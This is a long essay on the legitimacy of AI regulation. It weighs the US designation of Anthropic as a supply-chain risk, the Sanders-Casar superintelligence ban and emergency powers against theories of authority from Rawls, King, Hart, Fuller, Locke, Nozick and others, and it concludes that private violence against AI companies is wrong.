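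Its best argument is that commanders can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to a lawful mission. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* and complains that Judge Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeal judges also worried at the hearing that Claude was unpredictable, and that one called it a "fundamental black box".

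But every company's models are unpredictable, so that can't explain why the department singled out Anthropic. The contract term that Hegseth demanded wouldn't have made Claude more predictable either. The worry about refused missions is more specific to Anthropic, and it gives the department a good reason to buy from someone else, but no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in a civilian business. In the California case, the government's lawyers retreated on this point and told the judge that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists what they conceded).

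The exclusion from military systems can be defended as using the power for its proper purpose. The wider bans look much more like a penalty for refusing the contract, especially because they began the day after the refusal.

The department's procedure was also poor. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) states that it did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. By then the department had ordered its staff to remove the company's products. Giving the company notice and a chance to reply might not have changed Hegseth's mind, but it would have required him to state his reasons before acting. A court could then have compared those reasons with the purpose of the statute.

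### Vague crimes in the Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would at least be public, but Del Schlangen doubts that developers could tell what it forbids. In Reason, he points out that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

This matters less than it seems to, because the main ban doesn't depend on the phrase. It depends on whether a system can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which has its own problems as a test. In November the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen thinks people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly". He adds that "automate" has no such qualifier, so a model that automated even a small part of the work might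 be illegal. Casar's planned "skinny bill" would need a real definition of recursive self-improvement, because it would ban nothing else.

Schlangen also objects to the bill's penalties for reckless violations. Recklessness is a common standard in American criminal law, where it usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who races through a school zone can't complain that he didn't intend to hit anyone, but he at least knows what he must avoid. An engineer under the bill might know only that a model could turn out to have an ability that an official might later describe as great acceleration. A cautious engineer would also give up lawful research close to what the bill prohibits.

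The bill also raises a problem under Fuller's requirement that people be able to comply. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and the bill bans possession as well as release, so a lab could have an illegal system before anyone there knew it. A recklessness requirement would protect a lab that had no warning, but few leading labs could say that their next model was unlikely to help with AI research.

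American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Congress could reduce that danger by having the new department publish its tests before any prosecution, and by protecting a lab that promptly reports an unexpected result and secures the model. Engineers would then risk prison for ignoring a known limit, but not for misjudging the meaning of a vague word in the law.

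### Whether fair treatment makes people comply

Some defenders of fair administration also argue, on practical grounds, that people obey authorities who treat them fairly. The best-known evidence is in the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). His team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often respondents broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt they ought to obey the police and courts.

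People's own moral views were closely tied to whether they complied. Belief in the authorities' legitimacy also predicted compliance after Tyler controlled for other influences, while fear of getting caught added little. He found that the 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts judged fairness by whether officials had listened, been honest and tried to be fair, as well as by whether they had won.

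The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that nobody had shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. A law-abiding driver may be polite to the officer who stops her, get a polite reply, and remember the officer as fair, but she would have kept to the speed limit anyway. Repeated interviews help to show which opinion came first, but they can't rule out that a trait such as respect for authority produced both.

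Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a script in which officers explained themselves and invited comments. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' satisfaction fell.

A larger American trial, which David Weisburd, Telep and colleagues published in 2022, measured crime as well as opinion in 120 high-crime places across three cities. Officers at half of these places received five days of training in fair treatment, and recorded crime there fell by 14 percent relative to the other half. But residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police did not improve significantly, so if the training reduced crime, it may not have done so in the way Tyler's theory predicts.

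An AI lab with lawyers and shareholders also differs greatly from a motorist in Chicago, and research on Australian nursing homes offers a closer comparison. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that homes complied better at later inspections when inspectors had treated their managers as trustworthy, although the inspectors may have trusted managers who were already better. A lab that trusts its regulator might report a dangerous result sooner, which would be valuable because regulators depend on labs for much of their information. No experiment has tested this. Fuller's argument doesn't depend on such evidence, because a lab can deserve to know the rules even if knowing them won't improve its behavior.

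### Capture by industry and control by the state

A fair procedure also has to withstand attempts to manipulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI agency would be easy for the industry to influence because it needs experts, most of whom work for the labs. Large companies could also benefit from rules that burden smaller competitors, since a safety rule that costs $5 million a year is trivial for a giant company but may bankrupt a start-up.

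The American framework already favours insiders. The order tells officials to design it "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so mostly large companies have read the rules. They can plan launches around the review, while smaller competitors have to guess what it requires. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the text.

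Other critics, including Dean Ball, worry more that the state will take control of advanced AI for itself. Conner imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders could not easily find out if they had.

Just Security's article suggests that regulatory capture and abuse of power can happen together, even though a weak agency invites capture and a strong one invites abuse. A White House with wide discretion can reward friendly companies, and those companies may prefer a president they can influence to fixed rules that bind everyone. If so, limiting what the agency's officials can decide without explanation matters more than making the agency weaker or stronger.

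The obvious first step is for an agency to publish its standards, which it can do without revealing its tests. Developers would then know which abilities count, what result triggers a delay and how long the delay can last. If the agency also published written reasons for each decision, with any dangerous details removed, a company could compare its treatment with a rival's.

Appeals have to be fast to be of much use. Anthropic won a temporary order in California within a month of the designation, but the full ruling came only in late August, which is a long time in the life of an AI model. In a real emergency, an agency could stop a release first and defend its decision to a judge within days. The judge would need clearance to see the secret evidence, because otherwise the agency could defeat any challenge by citing national security.

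Expiry dates require officials to justify continuing a restraint. Conner wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Sanders and Casar pause, by contrast, has no end date. But deadlines can end useful measures when a legislature is deadlocked. A government clearinghouse for software flaws relies on legal protections that were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

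Independent audit is most useful for whatever has to stay secret. Auditors with security clearance could repeat a sample of the tests and check whether models with similar results got similar decisions. They could also read the access logs that the framework reportedly requires, to see whether officials had used a model for anything besides testing it. The auditors would have to report to Congress rather than the agency, and should be barred from working at a lab for some years afterwards, although that would make good auditors hard to recruit.

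## When a good rule lacks authority, or an authorised rule is bad

An honest and well-audited agency can still enforce a foolish law, or a sensible rule that no legislature gave it the power to make. Theories of just regulation mostly agree when a rule is good and its maker was entitled to make it, but they disagree when only one of these is true, as with the legislature's ban on a safe vaccine method and the general's copied licensing law.

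### Rawls on living with bad laws

Suppose Congress bans training AI models above a certain size, and one developer correctly believes, on good evidence, that the ban is a mistake.

In section 53 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that a law's injustice is not normally enough reason to break it, just as its legal validity is not enough reason to obey it. No voting procedure can guarantee just laws, because majorities make mistakes through ignorance or self-interest. Nor would other people accept a procedure that always decided in the developer's favour. Anyone who wants a working legislature must therefore risk suffering from "the defects of one another's knowledge and sense of justice". If the constitution is reasonably just, the duty to support it includes a duty to put up with some of the bad laws it produces.

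Rawls set limits on this duty. Over time, the burden of unjust laws should fall more or less evenly on different groups, and no single policy should weigh too heavily on anyone. He doubted that the duty binds minorities that have suffered injustice for many years, and he thought nobody has to accept the loss of basic liberties.

A mistaken AI ban would probably fall within these limits. The developer would lose money and some engineers would lose their jobs, but AI companies are not a group that the majority has mistreated for generations, and they have plenty of access to politicians. A ban that also forbade researchers to criticise it would fall outside the limits, because it would take away a basic liberty.

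Rawls also described a duty of civility, under which people should not use a law's faults as a ready excuse for ignoring it, nor exploit its inevitable loopholes. A developer who split one large training run into ten small ones to stay under the threshold would breach this duty, even if her lawyers approved. But she need not pretend to agree with the ban, because in Rawls's account citizens must comply with a democratic decision but may still judge it to be wrong.

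### King's tests and the penalty

In 1963, eight white clergymen criticised the civil rights protests in Birmingham, Alabama. Martin Luther King Jr., jailed there on a charge of parading without a permit, answered them in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963). He had to explain how he could urge people to obey some laws and break others. He agreed with St. Augustine that "an unjust law is no law at all" and offered several tests for telling which laws are unjust.

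King's tests cover content, authority and administration. A law has unjust content if it degrades people, as segregation did, or if a majority imposes on a minority a rule that it does not follow itself. A law lacks authority over people who could not vote for the legislature that made it, and Alabama kept most of its Black citizens from voting. King used his own arrest to illustrate unjust administration. He saw nothing wrong with requiring a permit for a parade, but Birmingham was using the requirement to protect segregation and stop peaceful protest.

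King thought people should break an unjust law openly, without hatred and ready to go to prison for it, rather than evade the law. In his view, a person who accepts jail to rouse the community's conscience shows "the very highest respect for law". Rawls later defined civil disobedience similarly, as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He reserved it for cases of substantial and clear injustice.

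A mistaken AI ban can still pass King's tests. The developer could vote, the ban applies to everyone, and it degrades nobody. But if officials enforced it only against companies that had criticised the president, it would resemble Birmingham's use of parade permits.

Even then, a developer who openly trains a forbidden model would expose other people to whatever danger the law was meant to prevent, whereas marchers without a permit, like King's, mainly risk their own safety and liberty. If she has misjudged that danger, her going to prison afterwards won't help the people she harmed. She could protest more safely by refusing to file a compulsory report and inviting the government to prosecute her. Neither King's argument nor Rawls's would excuse training the model in secret, because she would then be evading the law without asking anyone to change it.

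### Radbruch's formula

Some laws are so unjust that obeying them seems wrong. Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, tried to identify such laws after the fall of the Nazi regime. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), he blamed the principle that "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenceless against statutes that were themselves criminal.

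Radbruch thought that any statute does some good by making the law certain. Certainty is itself part of justice, since judges should not apply a law one way today and another way tomorrow. Under what lawyers now call Radbruch's formula, enacted law therefore takes precedence even when it is unjust and does the public no good, unless its conflict with justice becomes "intolerable". He admitted that he could not draw that line more sharply. He drew a clearer line at statutes whose makers did not even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality, which he thought were never law at all.

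A mistaken AI ban falls far short of either line, because legislators trying to prevent deaths are attempting justice even if they fail. A law confiscating AI companies that belonged to one ethnic group would cross the second line. In 1945 a court in Wiesbaden held that the Nazi statutes confiscating Jewish property had been void from the moment they were enacted.

### Hart and Fuller on the wartime informer

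After the war, German courts also had to decide what to do about people who had used Nazi law against their enemies. In one of Radbruch's examples, a clerk named Puttfarken reported a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer, and the merchant was executed. A court in Thuringia later sentenced the clerk to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who condemned the merchant were murderers.

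A later case led to a dispute between H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported remarks he had made against Hitler while home from the army. A military court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court tried her for unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. She replied that his remarks had broken the law and she had merely reported him.

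Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, understood the court to have convicted her by declaring a Nazi statute invalid. He thought this concealed a choice between two evils, letting her go free and punishing her for something that was legal when she did it. If Germans wanted to punish her, he would have preferred them to pass an openly retrospective law, so that everyone could see which principle they were giving up. Hart thought Radbruch had assumed that calling a rule law settles whether to obey it. Hart found it clearer to say that some laws are valid but "too evil to be obeyed".

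Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that Hart had taken the Nazi statutes at face value. One statute carried the death penalty but covered only public attempts to undermine the war effort. The other punished with imprisonment even private remarks that the speaker should have realised would reach the public. The Nazi courts had ignored such limits whenever it suited them. The regime had also used secret directives and passed a statute retroactively legalising more than seventy killings. Fuller concluded that judges could reject such a regime's statutes without appealing to any higher law, an early form of the argument behind his eight requirements. Like Hart, he would have preferred a retrospective statute, but his reason was to mark a clean break with the past.

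Hart was wrong to say that the appeal court in Bamberg had declared the statutes void, as *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited* (Dyzenhaus, 2008) explains. The court considered them grossly unfair but noted that they required people only to keep quiet, not to do anything wrong. It held that the military judges had been bound to apply them, but that the wife had no duty to report her husband and had used the court as her instrument. In a very similar case in 1952, Germany's Federal Supreme Court found instead that the military court itself had acted unlawfully, because remarks between a husband and wife were not public and a death sentence was out of all proportion. Hart accepted the correction in a footnote and said that readers could treat his version as hypothetical. Dyzenhaus considers this inadequate, because Hart still did not address how judges should interpret the laws of a wicked regime.

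The 1952 ruling is useful to a developer who faces a bad AI ban. Before she concludes that the ban is not law, or that she should break it, she can ask whether officials have read the ban correctly. Suppose an agency decides that a spell-checker "greatly accelerates" AI research because engineers type faster with it. A court can reject that reading without deciding whether the ban is just. If the court accepts the reading, the developer faces Hart's question of whether a valid law is too evil to obey, and a ban on spell-checkers, though absurd, would not be evil.

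The Bamberg court's reasoning also applies to anyone who exploits a bad law. If a company reports a rival's harmless project just to get the rival's founder imprisoned, the company acts wrongly even if the report is accurate and the judge must convict.

### The general's good decree

Now suppose the rule is good but its maker had no right to make it. The general's licensing decree copies the old law word for word, and laboratories that follow its safety standards are less likely to infect their neighbours. Laboratories should therefore follow those standards, just as they should have before the coup.

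This does not give the general a right to their obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a directive protects people's rights, the duty to comply can be owed to those people and not to the ruler who issued it. A laboratory could satisfy this duty while helping to remove the general from power. If the decree also required laboratory directors to swear loyalty to him, the neighbours' safety would give them no reason to swear.

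A restored democracy would still be wise to recognise the licences issued under his rule. Fuller noted that postwar German courts could not treat everything the Nazi government had enacted or decided as void, because undoing twelve years of legal business would have caused intolerable disruption. He also found no comparable decline in the ordinary branches of private law. Keeping the licences would protect people who had relied on them, without conceding that the general was entitled to issue them.

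### Locke and the burning house

An agency in a working democracy has less excuse for acting without authority than laboratories under a dictator, because it can ask the legislature for the power it lacks. Locke considered what officials may do before the legislature can respond.

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argued that lawmakers cannot foresee everything, so the executive may use its discretion for the good of society where the law gives no direction, until the legislature can conveniently assemble. He called this power prerogative and thought it sometimes extended to acting against the letter of the law. For example, officials may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading to the rest of the street.

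Prerogative is a dangerous power because any ruler can claim to be serving the public good. Locke held that the people may limit it by passing laws, and that doing so takes nothing that rightfully belongs to the ruler. He thought no judge on earth could settle a dispute between the ruler and the people over whether the ruler had abused this power. Modern constitutions let courts decide some of these disputes.

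### The steel mills and the power plants

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared a shortage of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He told Congress the next day, and Congress did nothing. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

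Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found no basis for the seizure in either. In 1947 Congress had considered allowing such seizures, but decided instead to let presidents ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. Truman had not done this, though the union had already voluntarily postponed the strike for longer than that. Locke's argument would have helped Truman little, because Congress was in session and had already considered the problem.

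Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied heavily on his separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. He also suspected that a general emergency power would encourage presidents to find emergencies.

Agencies face a similar limit. Mark and Scher describe *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 plan to cut power plant emissions. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to base its standards on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency counted a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power as such a system. The Supreme Court held that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" for a plan that could restructure the energy market,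 a requirement lawyers call the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

The Court did not have to decide whether the emissions plan was good policy. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the industry had already met the plan's target without it. She also argued that Congress often writes laws in broad terms so that agencies can deal with problems it cannot foresee. Locke gave a similar reason for allowing discretion.

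Mark and Scher expect the doctrine to apply to AI licensing because the economic stakes are so large, with private investment in AI passing $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency could require approval for AI models under its current powers. An agency that tried to license models under a law written for faulty household products would probably lose in court, however dangerous the models were.

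Kagan's objection has some force for AI, since Congress has struggled to agree on even mild rules. But when a bill fails, the old law stays in place, and the bill's opponents are as entitled to rely on that result as its supporters would have been if it had passed. If an agency then adopts the bill's rules on its own, it gives the bill's supporters what they could not win by a vote.

The Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic is a less clear case. The department did have a statute, but Congress may not have meant a power over exports to cover a model's customers everywhere, including Americans at home. In Jackson's terms, Congress's intent determines whether the department acted with Congress's permission or where Congress was silent.

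### Whether an emergency changes the answer

Suppose officials learn on a Saturday night that a company will release a model the next morning. Reliable tests show that the model can shut down hospitals without human direction, the company refuses to wait, and no statute covers the case. If the officials cut off the company's servers until Monday, they act much like Locke's firefighters. Huemer would probably agree, since the case resembles his example of the leaking lifeboat.

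The emergency justifies the officials' act but does not give them a general right to rule. The company should hold the model back because of what it owes the patients, and the officials could not use the same emergency to impose new rules on the company's chatbots. Their justification also weakens quickly, because by the following week they could have asked Congress for a temporary law. If Congress refused, they could no longer justify acting without a law by saying they had no time to ask for one.

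Officials in this position should behave much as King asked protesters to. They should act openly, admit that the law did not clearly authorise them, report to Congress and accept the consequences, which might include losing their jobs. The government should compensate the company if the model turns out to be safe, just as the man who lost his house to stop the fire deserves a new one. Their admission would also satisfy Hart's demand for candour. If the officials instead claimed that an old statute had covered the order all along, their successors could use the same reading when there was no emergency.

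Emergency powers are a poor basis for a licensing system. Mark and Scher think existing powers might allow restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency, but they point out that a licensing system is meant to prevent emergencies far in advance. If officials can see a danger that early, Congress has time to consider it.

### Yudkowsky on lawful and unlawful force

If officials may sometimes act without a law, someone who expects AI to kill everyone might ask why private people may not do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades and wants an international ban on it, rejected the idea that they may in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), published in April 2026 after attacks on AI figures. He makes one argument about the nature of lawful force and another about the effects of violence.

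His argument of principle is that when a state works well, people can predict and avoid its force. They know, for example, that paying their taxes will keep them out of jail. Force comes from a few sources, such as a country, a state and a city, and an ordinary person can learn their rules. He accepts that these rules may be terrible, as when a peasant must hand over two-thirds of the harvest, but thinks it still matters to the peasant that complying keeps him safe. He wants Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have nothing to fear except laws that Altman can know and obey.

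Yudkowsky's practical argument against unlawful violence is that it would not stop AI. If someone removed one researcher or ruined one company, others would take over the work and buy the same chips. Halting 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5 percent of a superintelligence's victims. A ban would therefore have to apply everywhere, which raises the separate question of enforcing it against other states. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which won't work however desperate the parent is. He adds that a movement that uses violence loses the sympathy of the public and politicians.

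Some readers questioned Yudkowsky's claim that the statistics favour nonviolence. One, who had reviewed the research on protests, was about 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work. Another replied that movements that succeed through violence tend to conceal or excuse the violence afterwards, so studies may undercount them. Yudkowsky's argument about replacement rests instead on the structure of the industry, in which many companies in several countries are pursuing the same goal.

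But an argument about effects counts against violence only when violence fails. If one machine were the only possible source of a catastrophe, the argument about replacement would not apply, and any objection to violence would have to rest on principle.

Unpredictability does not fully explain what is wrong with private force either. Suppose a private group published precise limits on AI training, warned every company, and used force only against those that exceeded them. Companies could predict and avoid that force. If ten groups each published different limits, no company could keep track of them all, so Yudkowsky is right to want a short list of sources. But even a single group would be imposing its own judgment on everyone else, and we need an account of authority like Kant's or Christiano's to explain why that is wrong.

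### Parliament and Charles I

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that this distinguishes states from everyone else. In the English Civil War, the commenter argued, Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king was violating, not because it was already part of the state. States can also be capricious, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

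The objection shows that holding office is not enough, as do the Nazi military courts. But Parliament is an awkward example, because although it may have begun the war in defence of the law, the people who ended it by executing the king broke the law to do so. In December 1648 the army removed members of the House of Commons who opposed putting the king on trial. The remaining members then set up a court without the consent of the House of Lords, and it condemned him.

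In chapter 13 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke held that the people keep a supreme power to remove or alter a legislature that betrays their trust. He gave this power to the community, for use against its rulers, so it does not follow that one person may attack a company because the legislature has declined to ban its product.

Such an attack would be wrong under several theories even if it worked. For Kant, nobody may enforce a private judgment about disputed rights while public institutions exist to settle them. Waldron and Christiano would object that the attacker is claiming more than an equal say. Anyone who takes public justification seriously would object to using force based on a forecast that others can reasonably reject. King and Rawls allowed some lawbreaking, but only if it was open and nonviolent.

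An instrumentalist such as Arneson cannot rule out private force in principle, though he could point to its long-run harms, including imitators and reprisals. Huemer thinks a private person may remove dynamite from beside a school when the police are too far away. But AI companies work in countries with open legislatures and courts, the danger from AI is disputed, and attacking one company would not remove it. So, as things stand, violence against AI companies or the people who work for them is wrong on all of these views.

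### Where the views part

The table applies the main theories to the three cases. The last column is based on the assumption that force would prevent a disaster, which Yudkowsky denies.

| View | Mistaken AI ban from a fairly elected legislature | Good AI rule from an agency without the power to make it | Private force that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results (Arneson) | Comply if defiance would do more harm than the ban | Acceptable if the long-run effects are good | Possible in principle, if its long-run costs are low |
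| Same rights as private people (Huemer) | No duty to obey, but the duty not to endanger others remains | Acceptable only to stop an immediate danger | Acceptable only as a last resort against an immediate danger |
| Public authority (Kant) | Comply and argue for repeal | No duty to obey unless public law gives the agency its power | Wrong while public institutions exist |
| Service (Raz) | Comply if the law is still a better guide than one's own judgment | Can bind if it helps people act on their reasons, for example by coordinating them | Gives nobody a duty to obey |
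| Democracy (Waldron, Christiano) | Comply and campaign for repeal | The legislature must approve it | Wrong where people have an equal vote |
| Public justification (Gaus) | Unjustified if a reasonable citizen would prefer no rule | Everyone must have reason to accept the agency's power as well as the rule | Wrong if it rests on a disputed forecast |
| Rule of law (Fuller) | Comply if the ban is public and clear and officials follow it | Wrong, because officials must follow the law too | Wrong, because it bypasses public rules |

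Evidence could change some of these verdicts. Arneson would have to reject the agency's rule if historians showed that agencies which exceed their powers in a good cause usually go on to abuse them, but he could accept it more readily if they showed that such agencies usually stop when the danger passes. Neither finding would change Kant's or Waldron's view, because their objection does not depend on what the agency does next.

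If the general were guaranteed to make only good rules, and nobody worse would ever succeed him, would his subjects have anything left to complain about? People who say no value authority as a safeguard for good content. People who say the subjects would still be wronged, because they live under one man's will, value authority for its own sake, and no experiment can settle the disagreement between the two groups.

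Since nobody can give such a guarantee, people on both sides have reason to want restraints on AI to come from an accountable legislature. They would still disagree about an emergency like the one on Saturday night, when people could die while officials wait for authority. Congress could remove most of that disagreement by passing a law in advance that says who may stop a release, on what evidence and for how many days, so that the officials who cut off the servers would be enforcing it. Conner's proposal for a temporary power would set these terms.

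## How much risk justifies restraint before harm is done

A law that lets officials stop a release must specify how dangerous a model has to be before they may use that power. Setting such a threshold is hard for anyone who believes in strict rights, as Robert Nozick recognized in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asked how small a chance of killing you would violate your right not to be killed. Counting every chance as a violation would forbid people to drive past your house, but counting only actual killing would let a stranger play Russian roulette with your head as long as the chamber turned out to be empty.

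Nozick considered the view that imposing a risk on someone violates their rights if the expected harm exceeds some limit. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage is an expected harm of $1,000, so imposing that risk would violate the person's rights if the limit were $500. But the natural rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it has no minimum harm on which to base a limit. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way for the tradition to set one.

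Small risks also add up. If 50 labs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent a year. Closing all 50 would be stricter than necessary, because a few could continue without much danger, but somebody has to choose which ones. Nozick conceded that people without a government have no institution entitled to make that choice.

### Nozick on prohibition with compensation

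Nozick rejected a policy of allowing any risk as long as the person who imposes it pays for the damage. People would still live in fear of some injuries, no payment makes up for others, and the person responsible may not have the money. But a ban can also hurt people who would have done no harm. An epileptic might drive all his life without an accident, and a ban on his driving would put him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars. Nozick held that others may forbid him to drive if they compensate him for that disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis.

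This principle of compensation covers activities that people generally do and that matter in their lives, so it does not cover Russian roulette. Nozick also thought that a factory's neighbors owe its owner nothing if they stop him from using an efficient but very dangerous process.

An AI developer is much more like the factory owner than the epileptic. Hardly anyone trains models with 10^25 operations, and a company barred from doing so can still write and sell other software. So the public would not owe it compensation for lost profits. Some of the developer's customers have a better claim. If the Sanders and Casar bill took away a model that a blind man uses to read his post, he would lose something important because of a danger he did not create. The state could compensate him with a less capable model that reads his post just as well.

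Nozick argued that the public may have a right to stop a dangerous activity only on condition that it compensates the people it stops. He was replying to the objection that the public either has the right and owes nothing, or lacks it and should leave the activity alone. His reply is consistent, but it makes his rights look less like firm constraints and more like protections that can be overridden if compensation is paid.

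### Hansson on fair shares of risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts with a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when others may override it. He doubts that they may do so just because total benefits exceed total risks. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to place nearly the whole burden on one person.

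A stricter rule would allow a risk only if it brought a greater benefit to the person who bears it. That would end road traffic, since you gain nothing from most strangers' journeys. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. For example, we each accept the risk from the other's driving, or you live beside a factory that makes my medicine while I live beside one that makes your paint. But a society could pass this test while giving all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So Hansson allows others to expose a person to a risk only within a system of sharing risks that is fair and leaves her better off.

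A hospital patient might get a faster diagnosis from AI but face a slightly higher chance that a cyberattack will shut the hospital down. This may well benefit her overall, but it would still fail Hansson's test if the labs' shareholders took nearly all the gains while patients bore most of the danger. A lab would have to justify exposing her to that danger, and benefits to other people would not be enough.

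Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it gives no figure for acceptable risk. It is especially hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a fair share. Even a defender of fair shares would need some estimate of how likely people were to survive and what they stood to gain to judge whether the risk was to their advantage.

### A hypothetical ban

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is some chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive unless governments ban it. A five-year ban would remove that risk, but it would also delay new medicines, and 100,000 more people would die each year as a result, or 500,000 in total.

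The ban breaks even when the chance of extinction is 1 in 16,000, because that chance multiplied by 8 billion equals 500,000. If the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, the chance would have to be ten times higher, or 1 in 1,600.

A 1 in 16,000 chance is roughly half the chance that an American will die on the roads in a given year, and governments regulate cars in great detail. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38 percent, about sixty times higher, though such forecasts are unreliable. But no forecast of extinction shows how much of the risk a ban would remove. A ban that drove research into secret and careless laboratories could increase the danger, and then a higher chance of extinction would strengthen the case against the ban.

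The result changes greatly if people not yet born count too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. At that number, the hypothetical ban would break even at a risk of 1 in 20 billion. The policy would then depend on telling a 1 in 20 billion chance from one a thousand times smaller, which nobody can do.

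Many philosophers reject this kind of reasoning, which they call fanaticism. Bostrom's own *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks there is almost no chance that the mugger will pay, so the mugger promises more, until even a tiny chance of the reward is worth more than the wallet. Whoever told the most extravagant story could control a legislature that reasoned like this. The legislature would also have to consider equally extravagant stories on the other side, such as that a ban would prevent the one invention able to deflect an asteroid.

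Ignoring tiny probabilities causes problems too. If a government ignored every risk of 1 in a million, it would have to allow a million independent activities that each carried that risk, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but it matters much less when the risk is 1 in 1,600, because a legislature can reject the mugger's reasoning and still take a risk that large seriously.

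### Steel and Sunstein on precaution

Legislators who don't trust any of these probabilities may prefer a precautionary principle, under which governments don't wait for full proof before acting against a serious threat. Hansson gives a good reason for lowering the standard of proof when the stakes are high. If you check a revolver and find it empty, you will probably say you know it is not loaded, but you will still refuse to let someone point it at your head and pull the trigger. Hansson also wants scientists to judge whether preliminary evidence is good enough to act on, so that governments don't react to misread data.

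In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel (2015) gives the principle three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what people should do about it. In one version, people should stop any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel also requires precautions to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means that governments should prefer the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

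The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects but leaves them with their disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes.

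In the hypothetical example, Sunstein is right if the principle forbids anything that could plausibly kill 100,000 people. That version forbids both training the models, which might kill everyone, and the ban, which would kill 500,000. Steel would reply that the ban fails his consistency test under that version, so the government needs a different version. If the principle covers only harms that kill at least a billion people, it still forbids the training but allows the ban, unless someone identifies a plausible way for the ban to kill a billion people too.

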